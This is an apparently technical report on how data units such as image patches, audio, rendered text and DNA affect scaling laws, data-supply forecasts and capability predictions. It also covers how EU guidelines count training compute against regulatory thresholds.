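Wang and colleagues point out that a model with 16-pixel patches gives a 224-pixel image only 196 tokens, although the uncompressed image takes about 147 kilobytes and a text of 196 words takes about 1.15. They see this as evidence that patches discard too much. But in their own results, using 256 times as many tokens improved accuracy by only two points, which suggests that most of the extra bytes matter little for recognising objects. Bytes can also increase without any gain in information, as when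 a picture is enlarged by interpolation.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) rejects bytes as a general unit partly because the choice of compression method can change storage size by orders of magnitude.

Audio models usually process sound in frames lasting a few hundredths of a second or less. The amount of data in each second depends on how the sound is stored. One second of CD audio takes about 176,000 bytes. According to Epoch AI's 2024 forecast *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, neural networks can compress audio to under 1,500 bits (about 190 bytes) per second and remain competitive with standard formats that use far more. A transcript of one second of speech holds two or three words, or about 15 bytes. The transcript omits the speaker's voice and tone, which matter for some tasks and not for others, so none of the three sizes is correct for every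 task.

Bits per byte has the same weakness, because on raw images or audio, much of the score would reflect how well a model predicts noise and fine texture.

Databases of AI models therefore mix units. Our World in Data (2026) explains that there is "no universal unit" for the size of a data set, which might be counted in tokens for text models, pictures for image models and clips for video models. A collection of a million 224-by-224-pixel pictures could be listed as 1 million pictures, 196 million patches or 50 billion pixels.

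### Models trained on text and images together

Scaling laws for models that learn from both text and images have to say how image tokens enter the compute formula. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) covers models with 300 million to 3 billion parameters. Some of them have a separate vision encoder that processes images before the main network does. For these the compute is

C = 6(N_v·D_v + N·D)

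where N_v and D_v are the encoder's parameters and tokens, and N and D are those of the main network. This is the module-by-module count described earlier.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) instead uses a single compute formula, 6ND, for models that both read and generate images. It measures text loss and image loss separately, and finds that the best amount of data grows with compute C as C^0.53 for text and C^0.63 for images. The ratio of image data to text data should therefore rise with model size, and be 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at 1 trillion. A fixed rule such as 20 tokens per parameter cannot suit both text and images.

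The gap is narrower in mixture-of-experts models, where the exponents were 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images. By the same calculation, the ratio would rise about 5-fold at 100 billion active parameters and 10-fold at 1 trillion. These extrapolations are uncertain because the experiments stopped at around 10²¹ FLOP and small changes in the exponents greatly change the results.

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated two compute totals, 6N times the text tokens and 6N times the multimodal tokens. Their multimodal data consists of captioned pictures and documents that mix text with images, and a multimodal token can be a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. They found that the best amount of text grows only as C^0.35, far below the exponents of 0.53 and 0.59 above. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they excluded vocabulary tables from model size and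 used losses from partly completed runs, which may explain part of the difference.

Wu and colleagues also measured how multimodal data affects text performance. Matching the loss of a text-only model took 4.7% more total compute with 10 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens, and 16.9% more with 30. These increases are smaller than the 10% and 30% that the multimodal tokens would add to the compute of an unchanged text run, so the multimodal data must have replaced some text. The published ratios imply that each FLOP of multimodal training replaced about 0.5 FLOP of text training in the first mixture and 0.37 in the second.

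The images themselves may have contributed nothing to this apparent exchange rate between images and text. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares training on real images with training on the same mixture after removing the visual content. At equal compute, the text losses differed by between −0.095% and 0.128%, averaging close to zero. The benefit that Wu and colleagues measured probably came from the captions and the text around the pictures. Images can still teach skills that text loss does not capture, and Wu and colleagues found that multimodal training improved answers to spatial-reasoning questions posed purely in text.

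### Text rendered as images

Some developers convert text into a picture of a page and have a model read the picture, because this can take fewer tokens. *VTC-R1* (2026) defines the compression ratio as the number of text tokens divided by the number of visual tokens for the same content.

The image's area and the patch size determine the number of visual tokens, as they do for photographs (*On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks*, 2026), so the amount of text on the page does not affect it. A page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives 4,096 tokens whether it holds 500 words or 2,000. Developers can raise the ratio of text to visual tokens by using smaller type or shrinking the image until the model starts to misread it. Glyph, a system described in *RAGOCR* (2026), automates this by searching over font size, layout and resolution.

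The best-known test is *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025), which measures how many visual tokens a model needs to recover a given number of text tokens. On English pages of 600 to 1,300 text tokens, precision was about 97% at compression ratios below 10 text tokens per visual token and fell to about 60% near 20, according to the summary in *Pixels for Programs?* (2026). At a ratio of 10 and four bytes per text token, each visual token covers about 40 bytes, over three times the length of the longest patches that Limisiewicz and colleagues tested.

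This measures only copying, and even 97% precision would be a problem for computer code or account numbers. The count of visual tokens also leaves out the vision encoder's compute, so a tenfold reduction in tokens reduces total compute by less than tenfold.

Fewer input tokens can also lead to a longer answer. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) cites one report in which three of four commercial models wrote 2 to 7 times as many reasoning tokens when the text came as images. Another study found outputs 5 to 19 times shorter for two open models. If P is the number of input tokens as text, c the compression ratio, d the number of output tokens, r the factor by which output grows and w the price of an output token relative to an input token, then images are cheaper only if

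P(1 − 1/c) > w·d·(r − 1)

Suppose a question has 10,000 input tokens and a 1,000-token answer, each output token costs five times as much as an input token, and the compression ratio is 10. Images then save money only if the answer grows by a factor of less than 2.8, a threshold within the reported range.

The main risk for forecasters is misreading token counts. If a developer rendered a training set of 10 trillion text tokens as images, at 10 text tokens per visual token, the set would contain 1 trillion visual tokens but nearly the same text.

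### DNA and protein models

DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters called nucleotides. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, treats each letter as one token. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, compare its training compute with that of several text models, including these two:

| Model | One token is | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
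|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | one nucleotide | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | a word or word fragment | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.28 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon 180B | a word or word fragment | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.78 × 10²⁴ |

Evo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 look similar in all three numbers. The compute figures can be compared directly. (The estimates leave out the extra operations that depend on context length, which Evo 2 extends to 1 million tokens late in training.)

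Comparing the amounts of data is much harder, because the ratio depends on the unit. DeepSeek-V3 processed 1.6 times as many tokens as the DNA model. If a text token takes four bytes and a DNA letter takes one, it processed about 6 times as many bytes. But DNA has only four letters, so each can be stored in two bits. Packing four letters into each byte raises the ratio to 25. As with text, bits per byte depends on the encoding. A model that gives each letter a probability of one quarter scores 2 bits per byte on the unpacked file and 8 on the packed one.

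DNA tokens also differ in how much a model can learn from them. Much of the DNA in complex organisms is repetitive, and Brixi and colleagues gave annotated repeats a tenth of the normal weight in the training loss. If repeats made up half a batch, they would use half the compute but make up only 9% of the total weight. The researchers also found that models trained on raw genomes of complex organisms did poorly on later tasks, so they selected more DNA in and around genes.

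Protein models commonly use one token per amino acid, and a gene needs three nucleotides to specify each one. The table that Brixi and colleagues give also includes a protein model, ESM 3, with 98 billion parameters, 771 billion tokens and 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 6ND formula gives only 4.5 × 10²³ for those numbers. The likely explanation is that 771 billion is the size of the data set and that training went through it more than twice. (A later section covers how laws treat models trained on biological data.)

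### Forecasts of the world's data supply

Developers of language models may run short of human-written text, so forecasters have asked how much images and video could add. Villalobos and colleagues put the text on the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. To convert images to text tokens, they cite an estimate that an image carries at least as much information as about three tokens of text, while image encoders often use hundreds of tokens per image. They took roughly the geometric mean, 30 tokens per image, and got 300 trillion tokens for the world's images.

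Villalobos and colleagues treat each second of video as one image, which should also mean 30 tokens. YouTube users upload about a trillion seconds of video a year, so ten years of uploads would come to 300 trillion tokens, but the paper's figure is 100 trillion, which matches a rate of 10 tokens per second. Dividing that figure by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic gives their total of 1,350 trillion tokens for all video. At 30 tokens per second, the total would be about 4,000 trillion.

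Epoch AI, the research group behind both forecasts, later assumed about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Its central rate of 22 tokens per image comes from an encoder that represents a 256-pixel image with 32 tokens from a small vocabulary. Each token can carry 11 bits, compared with 16 for a typical text token, so the image is equivalent to 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. Epoch AI considers 2 to 290 tokens plausible and calls the range "an extremely rough guess". Meta's Chameleon model uses 1,024 tokens for a 512-pixel image, well above that range.

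The next table applies different rates to the same pictures and video and adds 500 trillion tokens of text. The last column assumes 20 tokens per parameter, as Epoch AI does, so C = 6ND becomes C = 0.3D².

| Tokens per image or second of video | Visual tokens | Total with text | Compute-optimal training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0 | 500 trillion | 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2 | 40 trillion | 540 trillion | 8.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
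| 22 | 440 trillion | 940 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 30 | 600 trillion | 1,100 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 290 | 5,800 trillion | 6,300 trillion | 1.2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 1,024 | 20,480 trillion | 20,980 trillion | 1.3 × 10³² FLOP |

Going from 2 to 290 tokens increases the total data supply 12-fold. The largest compute-optimal run grows 136-fold, because compute rises with the square of the data. At the central rate, visual data would allow a run 3.5 times larger than text alone, although Epoch AI describes the gain as tenfold.

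The date when data runs out moves much less. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training sets have grown about 2.4-fold a year, and at that pace a supply 12 times as large would last less than three years longer. Growth might slow before then, which would lengthen the delay.

At a higher rate, developers would use more compute on each picture, but they would not have more pictures. The interpolation test by Wang and colleagues suggests that the extra compute helps only if the extra tokens carry new detail. The calculation also assumes that a visual token can replace a text token, but *More Than Seeing* suggests that image content barely helps text prediction. The larger figures are therefore better read as estimates of the compute developers could use on visual data than as forecasts of language ability.

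An earlier forecast, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?*, avoided the conversion by counting images separately. It projected that images would run out around 2046 if data sets kept growing at their past rate, or around 2039 if available compute determined their growth. A separate count is safer, but it cannot be added to a supply of text.

For scientific data, repetition matters even more than the conversion rate. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that astronomy and genomics produce the equivalent of about 10¹⁸ tokens, a thousand times their estimates for text, images and video. They set the figure aside because the data are so redundant and noisy. Epoch AI notes that at most 0.4% of the human genome varies between people. It estimates that biological sequence data total tens of trillions of tokens after removing duplicates, less than its estimate for either text or images.

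## From comparable losses to capability forecasts

Two models with equal bits per byte can have different capabilities if their input units differ. Among released models with ordinary tokenizers, loss predicts average test scores to within a few points. But in experiments that changed the unit, models with nearly the same loss scored 4 to 6 points apart. A gap that large can move a forecast by more than a year.

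### Evidence that loss predicts scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area, they collected about 100 million characters of text from web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers respectively, all recent enough that the models had probably not trained on it. They measured each model's loss in bits per character and fitted a straight line relating loss to average benchmark score. The correlation was −0.93, and the scores typically fell within 3.1 points of the line.

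The models came from many organisations and used different tokenizers, so this is good evidence that loss per character is meaningful across ordinary tokenizers, but weaker evidence about the effect of the unit itself. The figure of −0.93 can cover only the 19 general-purpose models, because the other 12 took only the coding or mathematics tests. Those 19 range from 6 billion to 72 billion parameters, and larger models do better on both measures. If the choice of unit changed scores by 3 points, the scatter around the line could hide the effect.

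The text also has to match the task. When Huang and colleagues used web pages to predict mathematics scores, or code to predict knowledge scores, the correlation was much weaker. They left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had probably seen benchmark questions in training.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, controlled the comparison better. They used over 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different points in training) to relate loss on general text to loss on the correct answers of benchmark questions. The relationship followed

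L_task ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where the E terms are the lowest losses the models could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved this curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer, the architecture or the model size moved it little or not at all.

After training on about 8 billion tokens of educational web text, a Llama model and a Mamba model, which have very different architectures, both had a loss of 2.90 on that kind of text. Their average losses on five benchmarks were 4.04 and 3.88. Training the same two designs on a different web collection gave averages of 4.78 and 4.75. Changing the data therefore changed the average loss about five times as much as changing the architecture did, though the first pair still differed by 0.46 on one benchmark, ARC Easy.

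The tokenizers in this study all split text into ordinary subwords, so the study did not test new input units such as bytes, patches or concepts. It also did not predict accuracy, only the loss on correct answers, and the next experiments suggest that this difference matters.

### Equal losses with different scores

*SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) compares two 8-billion-parameter models trained with the same vocabulary size, compute and context length in bytes. One used ordinary BPE and the other used SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words. The SuperBPE model's loss was slightly worse, at 0.7482 bits per byte against 0.7465, but it scored higher on 25 of 30 tests, and its average score was 43.8% against 39.8%.

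Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the loss is distributed. An ordinary model has very low loss on many easy words such as "the", "of" and "to", which SuperBPE often merges into longer tokens. When those three words were excluded, the SuperBPE model had the lower loss, by 0.02 bits per byte. It also made fewer very bad predictions, and the words that decide a test answer tend to be among the hardest to predict.

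Most of the 4-point gain came from the 12 multiple-choice tests, where the SuperBPE model gained almost 10 points on average. On the other 18 tests, it gained 0.3. The ordinary model scored 29.7% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, while the comparable 8-billion-parameter token model of Pagnoni and colleagues scored 79.1%. This suggests that the test required models to answer with an option's label, a skill they acquire abruptly during training. The SuperBPE model may just have been further along in acquiring it. The result shows that the ranking by loss can be wrong, but it isn't good evidence that longer tokens add 4 points to capability in general.

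A comparison of bytes and tokens shows a larger discrepancy in the other direction. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 1.28 billion parameters in their layers on up to a trillion bytes of text. Some models read Llama 3 tokens and others read single bytes, with context lengths that were equal in bytes. For each type, the paper fitted a curve relating loss to average accuracy on six tests. At a loss of 1.0 bits per byte, the curves give an average accuracy of 39.4% for token models and 33.8% for byte models.

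Marathe and colleagues also trained versions by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's probabilities. At the same loss of 1.0, the distilled versions would score 39.1% and 34.0%. Although the researchers conclude that both the training method and the unit affect the curves, the unit accounts for nearly all of the gap at this loss.

One possible reason is the amount of training text. A byte model of this design does 4.8 times as much arithmetic as a token model on the same text, so with equal compute it trains on about a fifth as much text and has less chance to learn facts. The SuperBPE model, which did better than its loss suggested, trained on 41% more text than the model it was compared with. But it gained at most 1.2 points on three tests of recalling facts without answer options, so extra text is probably not the whole explanation.

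### What loss measures that accuracy ignores

Schaeffer and Koyejo also tested whether models with lower bits per byte score better on benchmarks. They used 85 versions of one 24-layer network, which Clara Meister had trained on the same documents in the same order with different tokenizers. They measured bits per byte on each benchmark's own questions and answers. If lower loss meant better scores, the correlations between bits per byte and benchmark scores would be strongly negative.

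| Benchmark | Skill | Correlation of loss with score |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | recognising grammatical sentences | +0.02 |
| MBPP | programming | −0.22 |
| HumanEval | programming | −0.28 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | −0.30 |

Noise explains part of this. Scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. If those figures are ratios of standard deviations, even a perfect relationship would show up as a correlation of about −0.55 at a ratio of 1.2 and −0.91 at 2.4. Noise cannot explain the result for BLiMP, which had the most reliable scores and no correlation.

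The loss on a correct answer has three parts, of which accuracy uses only one. Let F be the event that the model gives one of the listed options, c the correct option and y the exact wording of the answer. Then

−log₂ p(y) = −log₂ P(F) − log₂ P(c | F) − log₂ P(y | c, F)

The first term is the loss on giving any listed option, the second is the loss on choosing the right one, and the third is the loss on wording it exactly as the answer key does. Suppose one model gives the listed options a total probability of 1%, with 60% of that on the correct one. Its loss on the answer is 7.4 bits. Another gives them 4%, with 40% of that on the correct option and 45% on a wrong one. Its loss is lower, at 6.0 bits, but it answers incorrectly.

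Schaeffer and Koyejo measured these terms in 49 trained models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. When a change of tokenizer changed the total loss on the answer text by 1 bit, the term for choosing correctly changed by 0.03 to 0.46 bits. Most of the difference in loss between tokenizers therefore had no effect on accuracy. (They found the same with option letters, but every model performed at chance there, so that result is weak evidence.) This also explains how the curves in *LLMs on the Line* could be stable while accuracy was not.

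Spelling and arithmetic depend even more directly on how a tokenizer splits text. For example, BLT scored twice as high as a token model on the CUTE spelling test. Ordinary text contains few spelling exercises, so a model could improve greatly at them without much change in its average loss. Longer units don't always hurt, though. The SuperBPE model scored 32.6% on CUTE against 31.3% for ordinary BPE, and 59.3% on arithmetic against 54.8%. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, Meister found that the way a tokenizer handles digits and line breaks correlated with accuracy, whereas measures based on information theory correlated with bits per byte.

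### Two-step forecasts

In their two-step forecast, Marathe and colleagues predict loss y from training compute C, and then the error rate z from loss:

y = b · C^a + c

z = ε − k · e^(−γy)

Here a is negative, c is the loss that remains no matter how long training continues, and ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss. Fitting the two steps separately lets a forecaster train many small models for the first step and add other developers' models to the second.

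The first step always needs a new fit when the unit changes. Limisiewicz and colleagues showed that both the best model size and the lowest loss depend on the bytes per unit. In Marathe's fits, using the token law for byte models would predict a loss 0.032 bits per byte too low at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 0.031 too high at 10²² FLOP, so no constant correction would fix both errors.

If bits per byte measured capability equally well for every input unit, the second step could stay the same. The table shows a test of this at 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, the most compute used for an ordinary token model in the study. Its losses and accuracies come from the published fits for ordinary training.

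| | Token model | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
| Text read | 990 billion bytes | 204 billion bytes |
| Step 1, fitted separately for each unit | 0.982 bits per byte | 0.972 bits per byte |
| Step 2, using the token curve for both | 41.9% | 43.5% |
| Step 2, fitted separately for each unit | 41.9% | 37.1% |

A forecaster who refitted only the first step would expect the byte model to be 1.6 points better, but it is 4.8 points worse. Both steps therefore need refitting when the input unit changes this much. Switching between two similar subword tokenizers may not require refitting the second step, but the SuperBPE result is a reason to check.

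The two steps also give different estimates of the compute at which bytes overtake tokens. The fitted losses cross just below 10²¹ FLOP, but the fitted accuracies cross at about 3 × 10²² FLOP, some 30 times as much compute. The accuracy crossing is an extrapolation, because the largest byte run used just under 10²² FLOP. The byte fit is also sensitive to the learning rate, with a final loss of 0.897 at the rate used here and 0.908 or 0.912 at the other two.

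The token fit predicts that accuracy would level off at 46.0% with unlimited training. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, trained on about 9 trillion tokens, scored 45.9%. This is encouraging, but the close match may be partly luck because Meta used different data and methods. There is no similar check on the byte fit.

Even if the crossing is real, it may not matter for larger models. All the models had the same number of layer parameters, and the longest token run used over 170 tokens per parameter. A developer with 20 times the compute would train a larger token model instead of training this one for longer. The byte model's advantage at high compute may come from doing more arithmetic per byte, which a larger token model would also do.

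To make the second step transfer better, a forecaster could replace general loss with the probability of the correct option relative to the wrong ones. This removes the effect of how likely the model is to give any of the listed options, which is the part that varies most between tokenizers. It works only for multiple-choice tests, because programs and written solutions can be correct in too many ways to add up all their probabilities. The forecaster would also need to check that each task scales predictably, since a reanalysis cited by Schaeffer and Koyejo found predictable scaling on fewer than half of the tasks it examined.

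### Converting a multiplier into time

If training compute doubles every d months, developers who adopt a design with a compute multiplier of m reach a given result earlier by

Δt = d · log₂ m

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that rate, NCP-ArchPreview's multiplier of 1.74, measured against ordinary models in small experiments, would bring a forecast forward by 6 × log₂ 1.74 = 4.8 months. A multiplier of 1.18, the highest that the later, larger comparison supports for the same design, would bring it forward by only 1.4 months.

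The result also depends on the doubling time. Ansari gives another figure, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, which is a doubling every 5.5 months and reduces the result from 4.8 months to 4.4. If growth slowed to a doubling every 12 months, the same multiplier would be worth 9.6 months, because developers would need longer to get the same gain by adding compute.

A constant multiplier shifts the whole forecast by a fixed amount of time without changing its slope. If the multiplier grows with compute, progress also speeds up. For example, if training compute doubles every six months and the multiplier grows by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, the equivalent compute for the old design doubles about every 5.8 months. The next table starts from a multiplier of 1.74 at 10²⁰ FLOP and gives the time shift for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

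| Change in the multiplier above 10²⁰ FLOP | Multiplier at 10²⁵ FLOP | Forecast moves earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.74 | 4.8 months |
| Grows 10% per tenfold increase in compute | 2.80 | 8.9 months |
| Shrinks 10% per tenfold increase in compute | 1.03 | 0.2 months |
| Falls to 1.18 at 10²² FLOP and continues to fall at that rate | 0.66 | no shift |

In the last row, the new design would need more compute than the old one, so the formula gives a delay of 3.6 months. Developers could avoid this delay by continuing to use the old design. An uncertain multiplier can therefore bring a forecast forward but should rarely push it back, as long as developers find out in time which design is better. Small changes in the trend can move the answer anywhere between zero and nine months.

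The measure used to calculate the multiplier can matter even more. In Marathe's fits, a token model would need 2.9 times as much compute to match the loss of the byte model trained with 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. At a doubling every six months, this puts the byte design 9 months ahead. But a token model would match the byte model's accuracy with about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a sixth of the compute, which puts the byte design 16 months behind. The 2.9 is uncertain because it extrapolates a nearly flat token curve, but the two measures clearly give shifts in opposite directions. All the multipliers in the table come from loss, so they may also misstate the shift in accuracy.

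### Scales that do not depend on input units

Forecasters can avoid the problem by comparing finished models on tasks. The score for a correct program or answer is the same whether the model read bytes, tokens or sentences. Three methods build forecasting scales this way.

Observational scaling laws use models that already exist instead of training new ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced them in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, with about 100 public models. They reduced many benchmark scores to a few underlying measures of capability, S, and found that within a family of similar models

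S ≈ θ · log C + ν

Families differ in θ and ν, which describe how efficiently they turn compute into capability. A second formula, an S-shaped curve, predicts scores on harder tasks from S. The researchers found that they could use simpler tests to predict how well GPT-4 performs as an agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps.

A new input unit would appear here as different values of θ and ν, so the comparison would give a multiplier in capability instead of loss. The comparison still needs C, and if outsiders estimate C from a published count of patches or concepts, their estimate will have the errors described in the earlier sections. Capability scores alone can rank the models, but they don't measure how efficiently each one used its compute.

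The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI launched in October 2025, doesn't need compute at all. It combines scores from many benchmarks by assuming that

expected score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, C_m is the capability of model m (not compute), D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply that benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare two models that never took the same test. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until spring 2024 and by about 15 points a year since. At the later rate, a model 5 points above another is about four months ahead.

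METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the length of tasks. It times human experts on tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of each model's success rate against the time the humans took:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January 2026 revision, it estimated the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. If one model has a horizon 1.5 times as long as another's, it is about two and a half months ahead at the faster rate.

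Compared with loss, these scales more directly measure what forecasters want to know, but they can't evaluate a design until someone has trained a capable model with it. Most new input units exist only in small or lightly trained models. Marathe's byte models average below 50% on six fairly easy tests, so they would fail nearly all of METR's tasks, and their time horizons would be too short to measure well. Time horizons are also hard to measure for a model strong enough to do most of the longest tasks in the collection.

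The scales also can't isolate the effect of the unit. Two finished models usually differ in data, size, later training and the software tools around them, and their scores reflect all of these. Past trends likewise include every improvement developers made over the period. A forecaster who extends such a trend and then adds 4.8 months for a new input unit may therefore count some of that gain twice. Adding it separately makes sense only if the new unit would make progress faster than the trend.

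## How laws and regulators count training compute

Laws set compute thresholds in arithmetic operations, so a model's legal status should not depend on whether it reads bytes, tokens or concepts. But developers have to estimate the number of operations, and the best-known shortcut is to multiply parameters by tokens. This shortcut can put a model whose parts run at different rates on the wrong side of a threshold. European guidance allows a more accurate count, but one of its footnotes could lead developers of small models to use the shortcut where it is very inaccurate.

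### The two European thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Act does not include a method for calculating training compute, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do.

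Under a second threshold, the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only indicative. A model that exceeds the compute threshold but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold.

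The consultation draft had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because academic and non-profit groups had trained several of its original reference models purely for research. It bases the new figure on eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters. Training seven of them took between 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The eighth, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the new figure.

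The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these rules and will do so according to its own interpretation.

### What goes into the total

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways, so one model can have two correct totals. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must use a cumulative total, which in general covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

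| Use of compute | Part of the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other parameter updates | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training older weights that the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
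| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

Generating private synthetic data can account for most of the compute that counts toward a threshold. Suppose a developer generates text with a model the same size as the new one and keeps the best tenth. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, so each token kept takes 20, compared with 6 to train on it. If the developer published the data, none of the generation would count, which gives companies close to a threshold a reason to publish.

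*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended excluding the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. It argued that the rules should treat companies that generate such data themselves the same as those that acquire it elsewhere. The Commission's rule is closer to the Act, whose recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the total.

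Erben and colleagues would still count the compute used to generate training data when that data depends on the current state of the model being trained. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. A formula that covered only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

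How to count distillation is less clear. The compute that trained the parent model does not count, but the parent must also process text to produce the probabilities that the smaller model learns from. The Commission's general rule suggests that this processing counts, and Erben and colleagues would include it. A parent with 300 billion parameters uses 600 billion FLOP per token in the forward pass, while training a 10-billion-parameter model on the same token takes 60 billion. Including the parent's forward passes would therefore make the total 11 times as large.

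Patch and concept designs also raise the question of whether to count the compute used to train their helper models. BLT's small patching model only finds boundaries, so its training probably falls under the exclusion for auxiliary models. The SONAR decoder produces the finished model's text, and the rule on reused weights suggests that its training does count. Including either helper would change a large model's total very little. Reusing a large token model would change it much more, because a developer who builds a byte-level model from the weights of a finished token model has to add the compute that trained the original.

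Erben and colleagues also proposed letting developers who build a mixture-of-experts model from several existing models count only the training compute of the largest one. Ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each would then count as 10²⁵ FLOP before any further training, whereas the total under the Commission's rule appears to be 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Two ways to estimate it

Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total can be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which could put it above or below the threshold. The European Commission describes two methods.

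**The hardware method** starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that training achieves. One of the Commission's example models took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which have a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. Lower precision uses fewer bits for each number, so chips can do more operations per second. Erben and colleagues support equal counting because models trained with the same number of operations at different precisions perform almost equally well. The peak speed in the formula must still match the precision the developer used. Peak speed typically doubles when moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, so using the 16-bit figure for an 8-bit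 run would halve the estimate.

The hardware method looks independent of the input unit, but it may not be. Developers often calculate utilisation from the speed of training:

utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second)

Substituting this into the first formula cancels the hardware terms and leaves the number of tokens multiplied by FLOP per token. If the developer set FLOP per token to six times the total number of parameters, the hardware method gives the same answer as the shortcut, including any error.

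Measuring activity on the chip would avoid this problem. Ansari notes that H100 chips already have counters that track floating-point operations. But the counters would also record the recomputation that the Commission excludes. If a developer recomputes the whole forward pass to save memory, the chips do 8 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of 6, so the counters would read a third too high. That error is 25% of the reported figure and would use up most of the 30% margin.

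**The architecture method** multiplies the number of passes made during training by the number of operations in a full pass, forward and backward. This works for any neural network as long as the developer counts the operations correctly. For "some dense large language models based on the transformer architecture", the Commission also offers an approximation:

C ≈ 6PD

P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. The formula is the same as 6ND, with P in place of N. One example model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

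The word "dense" is needed to exclude mixture-of-experts models. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would put its training compute at six times the systemic-risk threshold, while counting only the active ones puts it at a third. Erben and colleagues define the parameter count as active parameters from the start, which is safer.

The two methods often disagree. Across 23 estimates that Erben and colleagues compared, the hardware and parameter figures differed by an average factor of 1.4, even though the developers had disclosed the details both methods need. With a gap that size, a developer who reported the lower figure would be outside the Commission's margin if the higher one were correct. Erben and colleagues recommended that developers report both figures, so that the regulator could use a large gap to detect an error.

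### The test in footnote 13

The shortcut leaves out the part of attention compute that grows with context length. In footnote 13, the European Commission treats this omission as safe for large models, which for a dense model means having significantly more parameters than its context length in tokens divided by 12.

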